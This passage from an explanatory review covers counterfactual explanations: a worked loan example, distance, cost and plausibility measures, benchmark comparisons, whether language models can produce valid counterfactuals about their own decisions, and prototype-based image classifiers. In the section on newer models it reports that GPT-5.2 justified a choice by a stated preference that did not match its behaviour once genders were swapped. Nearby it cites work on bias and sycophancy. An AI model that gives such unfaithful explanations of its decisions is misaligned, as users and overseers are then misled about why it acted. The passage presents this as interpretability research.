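All four are valid. To compare their sizes, we can use the two measures of compactness that DFKI lists: proximity, which here is $d(x,x')$, and sparsity, which is

$$\text{sparsity}(x,x') = \sum_i \mathbf{1}[x_i \ne x'_i].$$

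Some researchers divide this by the total number of features. The name "sparsity" is confusing because a sparser answer has a lower score. The table also includes the Euclidean distance and a quadratic cost, which the next few paragraphs explain.

| Answer | Features changed | Distance ($L_1$) | Distance (Euclidean) | Quadratic cost | Cost if income can't change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: income | **1** | **0.116** | 0.116 | 13.46 | ∞ |
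| B: debt | **1** | 0.145 | 0.145 | 6.73 | **6.73** |
| C: months | **1** | 0.242 | 0.242 | 8.41 | 8.41 |
| D: income and debt | 2 | 0.133 | **0.096** | **4.68** | ∞ |

A, B and C tie on sparsity. A is the closest when the scaled changes are added up, but D is the closest by Euclidean distance, because squaring the changes before adding them favours two small changes over one large one.

The applicant's advice also depends on the range of each feature in the dataset, so adding another borrower can change it. If the dataset gained one borrower who owed 60, the range for debt could grow from 40 to 60. The distance of B would then fall to 0.097, and paying off debt would become the closest answer by the $L_1$ distance.

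### Searching under costs

Neither distance accounts for how hard a change is to make. Pragmatism does, through costs of the kind that Rawal and Lakkaraju propose in *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020). The simple cost formula given earlier grows in proportion to the change, while a quadratic one grows faster:

$$\text{cost}(x,x') = \sum_i c_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

Doubling a change now quadruples its penalty. With weights of 0.1 for income, 0.2 for debt and 0.01 for months, D has the lowest penalty of the four answers, at $0.1 \times 5^2 + 0.2 \times 3.3^2 = 4.68$, while A has a penalty of 13.46. If our applicant can't raise her income, perhaps because she is on a fixed salary, the weight for income becomes infinite. That rules out A and D and leaves B with the lowest penalty.

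A search could find a lower-cost answer than any of the four. When the score is linear and the cost is quadratic, the lowest-cost answer changes each feature in proportion to its weight in the score divided by its weight in the cost. For our applicant, that means earning about 2.6 more, owing 2.5 less and staying for 10 more months, at a cost of 2.93. If her income is fixed, she can owe 3.2 less and stay for 13 more months at a cost of 3.74, well below the 6.73 for B. A search under quadratic costs therefore tends to change every feature a little, whereas a search for sparsity changes as few features as possible. For a more complicated model, the program can replace the distance in $L$ with the cost and search step by step.

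In practice, a program enforces an infinite cost by leaving the feature out of the search. Markou and colleagues do this for race: their program generates new values for the other features and puts the original race back before it checks the decision. Some features can change in one direction only. For age, Markou and colleagues add the penalty

$$\max(0,\; x_{\text{age}} - x'_{\text{age}}),$$

which is zero if the person stays the same age or gets older. They also have a penalty that links two features, so that an answer which adds a degree must add some years too. Evaluators can then report the share of answers that satisfy all such rules, which DFKI lists as a measure of actionability.

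Even an answer that requires only small changes may not work as a plan. Dandl, Blesch and colleagues (2024), in *COUNTARFACTUALS*, point out that a counterfactual doesn't specify which actions would bring about the new values, and that working this out takes causal knowledge. Suppose our applicant follows answer A by moving to a job that pays 11.6 more. Her months in the job drop to zero, her score is $2.58 - 1.2 = 1.38$, and the bank refuses her again. To be approved after changing jobs, she would have needed a raise of 14.

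### Answers that no real case supports

The nearest point across a decision boundary can be somewhere the model knows little about. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, propose two checks against the training data. The first compares the counterfactual $x'$ with $a$, the nearest real case that the model correctly puts in the foil class:

$$P(x') = \frac{d(x', a)}{\min_{b \ne a} d(a, b)},$$

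where $b$ ranges over the other correctly classified cases of that class. A value near 1 means that $x'$ is about as far from $a$ as $a$ is from its own nearest neighbour. A high value marks an outlier. (Laugel and colleagues call this "proximity", though it measures what most of the literature calls plausibility.)

One test of the check used a two-feature version of the iris flower dataset. For one flower, a method that looks for the closest point of another class gave an answer with a value of 0.82, while a method that looks for the most confident prediction within a set distance gave one with a value of 12.98. Across the test set, 86.7% of the second method's answers had values between 0 and 3, but others reached about 14.

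The check can mislead because it relies on a single real case. If that case has no close neighbours, the denominator is large, and even a counterfactual far from real cases gets a good score. Dandl and colleagues describe a similar problem with measuring plausibility by the distance to the nearest real case, since that case may lie in a sparse region.

Laugel and colleagues' second check is *connectedness*. A counterfactual is connected to a real case if a chain of small steps leads from one to the other and the model gives the foil at every step. Formally, there must be points $e_0 = x', e_1, \dots, e_N = a$ such that

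$$d(e_i, e_{i+1}) < \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(e_i) = \text{foil for every } i.$$

The step size $\varepsilon$ has to be small, or the chain could jump over a region where the model gives a different answer. Researchers call a counterfactual *justified* if such a chain links it to a real case that the model correctly puts in the foil class.

For our loan model, any valid answer passes as long as the bank has correctly approved at least one person. The score is linear, so every application on the straight line between two approved ones is also approved. A more flexible model can give valid answers that fail. Suppose training accidentally left it with a small pocket of approvals around incomes of 43 and debts of 12, surrounded by refusals and containing no real borrower. "Earn 3 more" would be valid, with a distance of only 0.03. A search for the smallest change would return it, although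 nothing in the bank's experience suggests that such borrowers repay.

Laugel and colleagues built a classifier with pockets like this, and 17.8% of the counterfactuals for it were unconnected. This shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is, because they deliberately chose an extreme setting to create the pockets. The classifier labeled only 73% of new flowers correctly.

### No method wins on everything

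The broadest recent comparison is *CEL* (2026), by Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues. They put 14 methods and 18 datasets into one software library, because earlier studies had used different data splits, models and definitions of the same metric. Thirteen datasets involve classification and five involve predicting a number. The tests include two kinds of classifier, logistic regression and a small neural network, and each experiment is repeated on five splits of the data. Furman and colleagues choose the foil in advance and use each method to explain the test cases that didn't receive that outcome.

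They measure validity, the share of features changed, distance, and plausibility. To assess plausibility, they train a separate model to estimate how likely each combination of values is. For datasets with only numerical features, they use Euclidean distance on features scaled from 0 to 1, so D would be the closest of our applicant's four answers by their measure.

Most of the methods that explain individual cases reached perfect validity. Beyond that, each had its own strengths:

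| Method | How it searches | Result in CEL |
|---|---|---|
| CADEX | Looks for small changes that flip the model, under constraints | Closest answers, moderate plausibility |
| DiCE | Optimises a varied set of answers | Fewest features changed, moderate plausibility |
| PPCEF | Uses a probability model of the data | Near-perfect validity, high plausibility |
| CCHVAE | Searches a compressed version of the data | Near-perfect validity, high plausibility, 11.7 seconds on average |
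| CEGP | Moves towards a prototype of the foil class | Few features changed, 474.4 seconds on average |
| SACE | Adapts real cases | Much more distant answers |

Roughly as expected from their designs, methods with a model of the data give realistic answers, and methods that minimise the change give small ones. More surprisingly, when the task was to raise a predicted number by a fifth of its range, Wachter and colleagues' search gave more plausible answers than its one competitor, even though its formula has no term for plausibility. The search was also about nine times faster.

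CEL also includes methods that search for one piece of advice for a whole population. One of them, AReS, finds a single fixed change, which worked for only 17% of cases in a census dataset. This is to be expected, since "earn 11.6 more" gets our applicant a loan but does nothing for someone whose score is 0.5. GLOBE-CE and GLANCE, which fix the direction of the change but let its size vary from person to person, reached perfect or nearly perfect validity.

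Average distance can mislead when validity is low. T-CREx, a method that gives advice to groups, produced closer answers than GLANCE but rarely succeeded. A method that answers only the easy cases will have a low average distance, because those cases need little change. For example, an applicant with a score of 1.45 needs 1 more in income, a distance of 0.01. Someone who compared only average distances could choose a method that fails most of the people who need it.

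### The price of a realistic answer

Brughmans and colleagues ranked ten methods from 1 to 10 on each case and gave any method that found no answer the worst rank. They used 40 datasets and two classifiers, with 200 cases for each combination, which makes 160,000 attempts across the ten methods. The table gives average ranks for the four versions of NICE when the classifier was a neural network, where a lower rank is better.

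| Version of NICE | Sparsity | Proximity | Plausibility (autoencoder) | Plausibility (five nearest cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 1.42 | 1.86 | 4.07 | 3.86 |
| Proximity | 1.67 | 1.72 | 4.15 | 3.92 |
| Plausibility | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.27 | 2.76 |
| Neighbour, unchanged | 5.17 | 5.10 | 3.10 | 1.92 |

Versions that rank well on sparsity also rank well on proximity, but they rank worse on plausibility. The version that returns a real person's record is the most plausible of the four by either measure and the worst on sparsity and proximity. It even beats the version designed for plausibility on the measure that version optimises. Real records are also more likely to remain valid for a different model, which matters when a lender retrains its model. Ranks don't show the size of these differences, though, so a bank can't use them to work out how much plausibility it would lose by giving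 shorter answers.

All four versions of NICE and one very similar method found a counterfactual in every case. The other five methods failed in many cases, one of them in more than half. Speed varied even more. With the neural network, the sparsity version of NICE took 15 milliseconds on average and DiCE took 131 seconds. Part of that gap arose because Brughmans and colleagues ran DiCE without the model's gradients to treat every method alike.

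Making the smallest change can conflict with plausibility because that change ends just across the decision boundary, where there is often little data. Dandl and colleagues tested this on synthetic datasets with 2 to 20 features, where they knew how likely each case really was. They explained ten cases from each dataset. More plausible answers tended to be further from the original case and to change more features, but with so few cases they say only that these properties "might be associated".

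They also used the synthetic data to test measures of plausibility. They trained a *random forest*, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to distinguish real data from made-up data. They then used the trees to generate more realistic made-up data, and repeated this until the forest could no longer distinguish the two. The final trees gave a fair estimate of how common each combination of values is. This estimate had a median correlation of 0.84 with the true likelihood, compared with 0.69 for the distance to the nearest real case. Many studies use a measure similar to that distance, so small differences in plausibility between methods may not mean much. Brughmans and colleagues found that four measures of plausibility agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.75.

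A method can do well on sparsity and still give many invalid answers, as Markou and colleagues' results show. They compared their method with ten others on four datasets. CEM, which makes small changes and uses an autoencoder to keep them realistic, always changed the fewest features. On one large dataset of incomes, it changed an average of 0.55 features, but only 54.59% of its answers were valid. Their own method's answers were always valid and changed between four and five of the nine features.

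CEM's average of 0.55 changed features probably leaves out the numerical features, because the same results show an average of 0.55 *categorical* features changed and a substantial distance in the numerical ones. If the average did cover all features, at least 45% of CEM's answers would have changed nothing.

Markou and colleagues also report that 91% of their answers satisfied the rule that age can't fall, compared with 8% for DiCE and 4% for FACE, a method that follows paths through dense data. They trained their program with a penalty for breaking this rule, which gives it an advantage on this measure. The low figures for DiCE and FACE are also strange, since choosing ages at random would satisfy the rule about half the time.

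### What the scores leave open

These benchmarks are useful for comparing methods once someone has decided what to measure. A bank that wants short answers, for example, can see that the sparsity version of NICE reliably gives them. But different methods score best on sparsity and on plausibility, and the benchmarks don't show which matters more, because no experiment of this kind measures an outcome such as whether applicants later got their loans.

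The choice of distance can change the answer an applicant gets even when it doesn't change how methods rank. Brughmans and colleagues compared methods over thousands of cases and got nearly the same ranking whichever distance they used, with correlations above 0.9 between four versions. But our applicant would be told "earn 11.6 more" under one distance and "earn 5 more and owe 3.3 less" under another.

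Dandl and colleagues avoid choosing by returning a *Pareto set*, which contains every answer that no other answer beats. One answer beats another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If we judge our applicant's four options by sparsity, $L_1$ distance and quadratic cost, the Pareto set contains A, B and D. It excludes C because B changes the same number of features with a smaller $L_1$ distance and a lower quadratic cost.

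The sets of counterfactuals can be large. In an example from Dandl and colleagues, a model rates a batch of Taiwanese coffee as bad, and their method finds at least twelve ways to change the rating to good. One is to grow the coffee about 150 metres higher. Another is to grow a different variety in Colombia, which is a realistic description of good coffee but doesn't help a farmer in Taiwan.

Combining the measures into a single score still requires choosing the weights. If we add a penalty for each changed feature to the quadratic cost, D scores better than B when the penalty is below 2.05 and worse when it is above. The loan data determine neither the penalty nor the cost weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01.

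Adding more metrics doesn't solve this problem either. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that using more metrics didn't improve predictions of people's ratings and often made them worse. The weights would have to come from the people who receive the explanations. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) tried to estimate them by giving 41 participants realistic credit applications.

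## Whether language models can give their own counterfactuals

The methods described so far need a separate program to search for a changed input. A user can ask a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, what would have changed its answer. If our applicant's bank used a language model, the model might reply, "I would have approved you with an income of 50,000." Researchers call this a *self-generated counterfactual*.

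Anyone who can query the model can check such a reply:

1. Give the model the original input and record its decision.
2. Ask it for a changed input that would have led to the foil.
3. Put the changed input to the same model in a *fresh context*, a new conversation that contains nothing from the earlier one.
4. See whether the decision flips.

The fresh context keeps the first decision from influencing the second. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different outputs for the same input, so one repeat may still not be enough. It is safer to ask several times and compare how often each decision comes up.

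These steps test validity. To test whether the change was also as small as possible, the experimenter has to know the smallest change that would have worked. This is practically impossible for ordinary text, because nobody can try every edit.

### Mapping the whole boundary

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, got round this problem with tasks small enough to try every input:

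| Decision | Features | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | Age, education | 1,920 |
| Does this house cost over $1.5 million? | Area, bedrooms, bathrooms, floors | 1,600 |
| Does this patient have heart disease? | Age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol | 1,936 |

The researchers wrote each input out in words and recorded each model's decision on every input. With all the decisions recorded, they could look up whether any counterfactual was valid and which valid one was closest. The model's accuracy about incomes or house prices didn't matter, because the counterfactuals were supposed to explain the model's decisions.

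For every input, they then asked for a counterfactual in two ways. The *free* prompt asked the model to revise the data so that its answer would have been the other one. The *minimal* prompt asked for the smallest change that would flip the decision and explained how to measure it. The measure was Gower's distance, which is the range-scaled distance from the loan example divided by the number of features. If $x^*$ is the closest input that gets the other decision, the *excess distance* of a valid counterfactual $x'$ is

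$$\text{excess}(x') = d(x, x') - d(x, x^*).$$

Suppose a model puts a house below $1.5 million if it has 2,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors. Suppose also that the closest house it puts above that price is the same one with 6,000 square feet. Three possible replies would score as follows:

| Reply | Distance | Valid? | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 square feet, 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms, 4 floors | 0.67 | Yes | 0.56 |
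| 6,000 square feet, the rest unchanged | 0.11 | Yes | 0 |
| 2,500 square feet, the rest unchanged | 0.01 | No | – |

The seven models mostly gave replies like the mansion when asked for any counterfactual and like the 2,500-square-foot house when asked for a minimal one. Each cell below gives the share of counterfactuals that were valid, followed by the average excess distance of the valid ones.

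| Model | Income, free | Income, minimal | House, free | House, minimal | Heart, free | Heart, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99%, 0.15 | 50%, 0.02 | 100%, 0.32 | 15%, 0.01 | 100%, 0.19 | 32%, 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100%, 0.14 | 15%, 0.03 | 100%, 0.41 | 10%, 0.01 | 100%, 0.30 | 25%, 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89%, 0.11 | 11%, 0.01 | 92%, 0.35 | 13%, 0.01 | 94%, 0.41 | 34%, 0.02 |
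| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93%, 0.06 | 10%, 0.01 | 78%, 0.30 | 21%, 0.03 | 91%, 0.30 | 25%, 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100%, 0.11 | 67%, 0.02 | 100%, 0.37 | 18%, 0.07 | 100%, 0.47 | 23%, 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99%, 0.15 | 52%, 0.03 | 100%, 0.38 | 19%, 0.05 | 100%, 0.34 | 19%, 0.01 |
| o3 | 100%, 0.16 | 50%, 0.02 | 100%, 0.42 | 40%, 0.01 | 100%, 0.50 | 32%, 0.02 |

With the free prompt, the models found the closest valid input only 2.9% of the time on average. The minimal prompt raised this to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. The two DeepSeek models and o3, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, had no consistent advantage.

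Low validity makes average distances misleading here too, because the small distances under the minimal prompt come mostly from inputs that were already near the decision boundary.

The pattern held when the experimenters made the models' outputs more random. It also held for Llama 3.3 70B under twenty rewordings of each prompt and three other distance measures. (The paper says the distance comparison used house prices, but its figures for Gower's distance match the income task.)

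### Why a valid answer can tell a user little

A model can give a valid counterfactual without being able to predict where its decisions change. Larger houses cost more, so a model asked to turn a cheap house into an expensive one can safely answer with the largest house in the dataset. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one above $1.5 million, it gave exactly that house in 46% of cases.

For our loan applicant, the equivalent would be "earn a million, owe nothing and stay in your job for thirty years". Almost any lender's model would approve that application, so the reply would be valid, but it wouldn't tell her whether her income was 1,000 or 100,000 short, or whether her debt mattered.

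Invalid replies to the minimal prompt can do more harm, because "earn 1,000 more" looks like a plan she could follow.

### Free text and newer models

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, got much higher validity from prompts that asked for minimal edits. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on judging whether a film review was positive and whether a statement followed from a passage. With the basic prompt, the share of edited reviews that flipped the decision rose from 3% for the smallest Llama model to 82% for the largest, and from 17% to 94% for Qwen. On the passage task, it rose from 22% to 87% for Llama and from 53% to 94% for Qwen. Across all the experiments, each doubling in model size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points.

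These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because it is easy to edit a film review so that it crosses the boundary by a wide margin. In an example from the prompts, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. The edit reverses every judgement in the sentence, though reversing one or two might have been enough. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close the edited text was to the original, but they don't claim that the edits were the smallest possible.

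They also tried asking the model to list the words behind its decision before it edited them. This usually kept the edits closer to the original text and to the words that human annotators had marked as important. The paper's discussion concludes that listing the words first made the edits less likely to flip the decision, but the detailed results are mixed. The flip rate was higher than with the basic prompt in 11 of 20 settings and lower in 9. It was lower on both tasks for each of the three largest Qwen models, so an edit that looks more sensible to a person isn't necessarily a better guide to how the model decides.

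Although that study is from September 2026, its models date from 2024. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including the more recent GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but on a different task. Each model made a decision and explained it in ordinary words. Five other models then predicted its decision on a similar case, usually a real record that differed in one or two features, both with and without the explanation. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

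$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If the predictors were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain would be 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about what would change a decision. But depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and gave a preference for not intervening as its reason. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

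An explanation can help in this test without locating the decision boundary. "Your debt counted against you" would help someone guess what the model would do with a much lower debt, but not how much lower the debt must be to change the decision. None of these 2026 studies repeated the full mapping on newer models, so the low validity of minimal counterfactuals has still been shown only in models from 2024 and early 2025.

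### Missing self-knowledge or poor search?

To find the smallest change, a model has to predict its own decisions on other inputs and search for the closest input that would change the decision. If it predicted perfectly but searched badly, its counterfactuals would be valid but larger than necessary. The minimal prompt mostly produced invalid counterfactuals, which suggests that the models predicted their decisions wrongly or didn't try to predict them.

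Mayne, Kearns and colleagues checked some other explanations. One was that the decision boundary might move from one query to the next. They reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under every wording. Another was that the models might not be able to compare distances. When asked to pick the closest of four houses, the models without a reasoning step were right 58% to 72% of the time, while o3 and the two DeepSeek models were right at least 98% of the time. Difficulty comparing distances might therefore explain some of the weaker results, but not those of o3 and the DeepSeek models.

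The researchers also read 30 samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote while it worked on house prices. The model compared distances correctly but never predicted its own decision about the changed house. They then gave it a six-step procedure: propose a change, predict its own answer, check whether the decision flips, adjust the change, repeat for at least five candidates, and choose the closest valid one. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the model's predictions of its own answers were often wrong. In one case, it wrongly predicted that removing 500 square feet from a five-bedroom, 10,000-square-foot house would bring the price below $1.5 million.

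Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested what happens when a model doesn't have to predict its own counterfactual decision. They gave 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, to GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, and varied the person's race and gender. They asked each model what it would have decided without those details, then compared its answer with its actual decision when they were missing. They measured the gap in log-odds, where a difference of 1 multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7.

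With no special instruction, the average gap was 3.85 for GPT-4.1 and 1.34 for Qwen. Asking the models to imagine not knowing the details widened it to 9.24 and 5.46. When the experimenters supplied the answer from a copy of the model that had not been given the details, both models mostly adopted it, and the gap fell below its original level. So the models could use correct information about their own decisions but couldn't produce it by imagining. This fits the view that prediction is the weak point, though the experiment didn't ask the models to search for a smallest change.

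An experiment that separated the two abilities could use the house-price task under three conditions:

- **Prediction only:** the experimenter chooses the changed houses, and the model predicts what a fresh copy of itself would decide about each.
- **Search only:** the model gets a written pricing rule, like our loan formula, and looks for the smallest change that reverses the result.
- **Search with a fresh copy:** the model looks for the smallest change to its own decision and can send a limited number of candidates to a fresh copy.

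If querying a fresh copy of itself brought the model's counterfactuals close to the minimum, the main obstacle would have been poor prediction of its own decisions. If the counterfactuals became valid but stayed too large, the obstacle would be searching for smaller ones. The limit on queries could be fairly low. Area has 20 possible values, so if only area can change and the decision switches once as it grows, a model that halves the remaining range with each query needs at most five.

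### Training models to predict themselves

Ordinary training may give a language model little reason to learn how it would behave in another conversation, so some researchers have tried to teach this directly. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a word or someone's opinion into a question and trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to predict whether the insertion had changed their answer. For example, if a question says that Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, inserting "secretly" before "stays" might change a model's answer from "he is being helpful" to "he wants the credit".

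For inserted words, the correlation between predicted and actual influence on new test questions rose from about −0.01 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. The models still failed to mention the influential words when they explained their answers. A second method rewarded them for mentioning an insertion only when it had mattered, which brought the correlation between mention and influence to 0.54 and 0.40. Training on one kind of insertion carried over poorly to the other. Cheah and colleagues recorded before training which insertions mattered, and they warn that part of the gain could come from the models' decisions moving towards those records.

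Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used a wider range of changes. They had one AI system look for surprising behaviour in another and test possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when two parameters were named "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min". They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, including on kinds of prompt that weren't in the training data, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that saw only the conversation.

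The evidence is mixed on whether a model has information about itself that an outsider couldn't learn. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on records of their own behaviour and of each other's, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Mayne, Kang and colleagues, however, found that a model's own explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than those from explanations by outside models that had given the same answer.

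The two results may be compatible. The outside models that wrote explanations were not trained on the other model's past behaviour, and might have caught up if they had been. The models also differed, since Karvonen and colleagues ran this comparison on only two small ones.

Whether a model has special access to its own decisions may not matter much to a bank. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone who can query the model can change the input and see whether the decision changes. The bank could treat the model's counterfactual as a suggestion, test it in a fresh context several times, and then try smaller changes before sending the applicant anything.

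## How prototype models answer "why not?"

Users have to check a language model's counterfactuals about its own decisions because they may be wrong. Part-prototype models reduce that problem for images. They classify a photograph by comparing it with learned example parts, and they show the user those same comparisons as the explanation. Someone who asks why the model labelled a bird a sparrow rather than a finch can look up how well the photograph matched the finch parts and work out how much better the match would have had to be for the model to choose finch.

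### From patches to a score

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, the model on which most later ones build. They tested it on car models and on a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species. It classifies a photograph in five steps:

1. A convolutional neural network, a common kind of network for images, turns the photograph into a *feature map*. This is a 7 × 7 grid in which each cell holds a list of 128 to 512 numbers describing one part of the photograph.
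2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The model computes the squared distance $d^2$ between the prototype and every cell.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity, $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
4. It keeps the highest of the 49 similarities, which measures how strongly the part appears anywhere in the photograph.
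5. For each class, it multiplies every prototype's similarity by a weight and adds up the results. The class with the highest total wins.

Each class has ten prototypes, so the bird model has 2,000. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, a perfect match gives a similarity of 9.2 and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.69. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a red-bellied woodpecker's head matches a prototype from its own species with a similarity of 6.5, and its wing matches another at 4.4.

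The training encourages contrast between classes. One penalty grows if a photograph has no patch close to a prototype of its own class, and another grows if it has a patch close to a prototype of a different class. A sparrow prototype should therefore represent something sparrows have and other birds lack. The program then replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a real training photograph of the same class, so the user can view it as an image.

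Each prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. The last stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues want the model to rely less on reasoning of the form "this is a sparrow because it isn't a finch".

### A sparrow that could have been a finch

Suppose a small ProtoPNet has two classes, two prototypes per class and the starting weights. For one photograph, it finds these matches:

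| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow head | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| Sparrow wing | 1 | 0.69 |
| Finch head | 0.5 | 1.10 |
| Finch wing | 2 | 0.41 |

The sparrow similarities add up to 3.09 and the finch similarities to 1.50. Each class's score is its own total minus half of the other's, so "sparrow" scores 2.34 and "finch" scores −0.04. "Sparrow" leads by $1.5 \times (3.09 - 1.50)$, or about 2.4.

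If only one match can change, a change to either head could flip the decision:

- **By presence:** the bird's head looks more like a finch's. The squared distance to the finch head would have to fall from 0.5 to below about 0.073.
- **By absence:** the bird's head looks less like a sparrow's. The squared distance to the sparrow head would have to rise from 0.1 to above about 0.80.

The negative weights do not change these thresholds. They widen the lead from 1.6 to 2.4, but the decision still flips when the two totals are equal. This would change if training gave the prototypes different weights.

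The two answers are exact, but their units mean nothing to a birdwatcher. Nobody can tell by looking which photograph would have a squared distance of 0.073. A real change to the head would also probably alter its distance to both head prototypes.

Answers by absence are harder than answers by presence, because the model scores each prototype only by its best-matching patch. One finch-like patch anywhere in the image is enough to raise the finch score, while the sparrow score falls only if every patch is unlike the sparrow head. Nauta and Seifert give the example of a car with one tyre hidden, where the model can still detect a tyre prototype on the other wheels. With 200 species, removing evidence for the sparrow might also lead the model to choose a third species instead of the finch.

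### Tracing a path back up a tree

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) puts the prototypes into a decision tree called ProtoTree. Each branching point, or *node*, has one prototype. A photograph goes right if it contains the part shown in the prototype and left if it doesn't, until it reaches a *leaf*, which gives the class. The prototypes don't belong to particular classes.

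During training, each node splits the photograph, sending a share of $e^{-d}$ right and the rest left, where $d$ is the distance between the prototype and the closest patch. The prediction is an average over all the leaves, weighted by how much of the photograph reaches each one. After training, the model can instead follow a single path by taking the larger share at every node, which means going right whenever $d$ is below about 0.69. On the bird photographs, this lowered accuracy only from 82.20% to 82.07%. The paths had 8.3 nodes on average.

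In one example from the paper, the model identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the lack of a black stripe near the eye. To find out why the model didn't choose another species, Nauta and Seifert suggest starting at the tanager's leaf and going up the tree to the first node that has a path to the other species.

Suppose the tree checks for the chest, the wing and the stripe in that order. A bird with the stripe would be species B. A bird without the black wing would go to a node that checks for a crest, and would be species C if it had one and D if it didn't.

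| Question | Node where the paths part | What would have had to be different |
|---|---|---|
| Why not B? | Eye stripe | A stripe near the eye |
| Why not C? | Black wing | No black wing, and a crest |
| Why not D? | Black wing | No black wing, and no crest |

The result at the node where the paths split always has to change, but that may not be enough. If the tanager has no crest, removing its black wing leads to D rather than C.

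The decision at the lowest node also isn't always the easiest to change. Suppose the share going right was 0.02 at the eye stripe and 0.52 at the black wing. A slightly fainter wing would have changed the decision, while the stripe would have needed to be much clearer. So if the user only wants to know what would have led to *any* other species, working upwards and stopping at the first node can miss the smallest change.

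A tree can also reveal bad reasons. One node in the paper separates gray catbirds from black terns by checking for a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs usually have sky or water behind them. "Without the leaf, it would have been a tern" may be a valid counterfactual, but it describes the background rather than the bird.

### Adding up a scoring sheet

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) returned to adding up evidence, but with far fewer terms in the sum. At each cell of the feature map, the model divides a total of 1 among all the prototypes, ideally giving nearly all of it to one. A prototype's *presence score* is the highest value it gets in any cell. A class's score is the sum of the presence scores, each multiplied by its weight for that class. Most weights are zero and none are negative.

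Suppose two sparrow parts have presence scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and weights of 2 and 1. "Sparrow" then scores 0.9 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. One finch part has a presence score of 1 and a weight of 1.5. Another has a weight of 2 but is missing, so "finch" scores 1.5. The model would have chosen "finch" if the missing part had a presence score above 0.55.

Because there are no negative weights, no part can count directly against a class. Finch scores lower than sparrow only because the scores for its own parts add up to less. If a photograph contains no relevant parts, every class scores close to zero and the model can give no answer. In one test on a model for cats and dogs, thresholds that accepted 95% of the pet photographs also accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. ProtoTree can't withhold an answer in this way, because a photograph in which it finds no prototypes still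 reaches the leftmost leaf.

On the bird dataset, the three models compare as follows:

| Model | Prototypes in the model | Prototypes used for one decision | Accuracy | Effect of a missing part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 2,000 | 79.2% | Less support for its class, slightly more for others |
| ProtoTree | 202 | 8.3 on average | 82.2% | Sends the photograph down the other branch |
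| PIP-Net | 495 | 10, of which 4 support the chosen class | 84.3% | Adds nothing |

The accuracies come from models with different underlying networks, so they don't show which way of reasoning works best.

### Swapping regions between photographs

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) answers "why not?" for ordinary image classifiers, which have no prototypes. The method needs a second photograph that the model assigns to the foil. It copies cells from that photograph's feature map into the original's until the decision changes, much as NICE copies values from a real borrower. Two 7 × 7 feature maps allow 2,401 swaps. The program tries them all, keeps the one that most increases the probability of the foil, and repeats.

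On the bird photographs, changing the decision took an average of 7.4 swaps (15% of the grid) for a random foil and 5.3 (11%) for a species with similar features. Because the program chooses one swap at a time, it may miss a smaller set of swaps that would also work.

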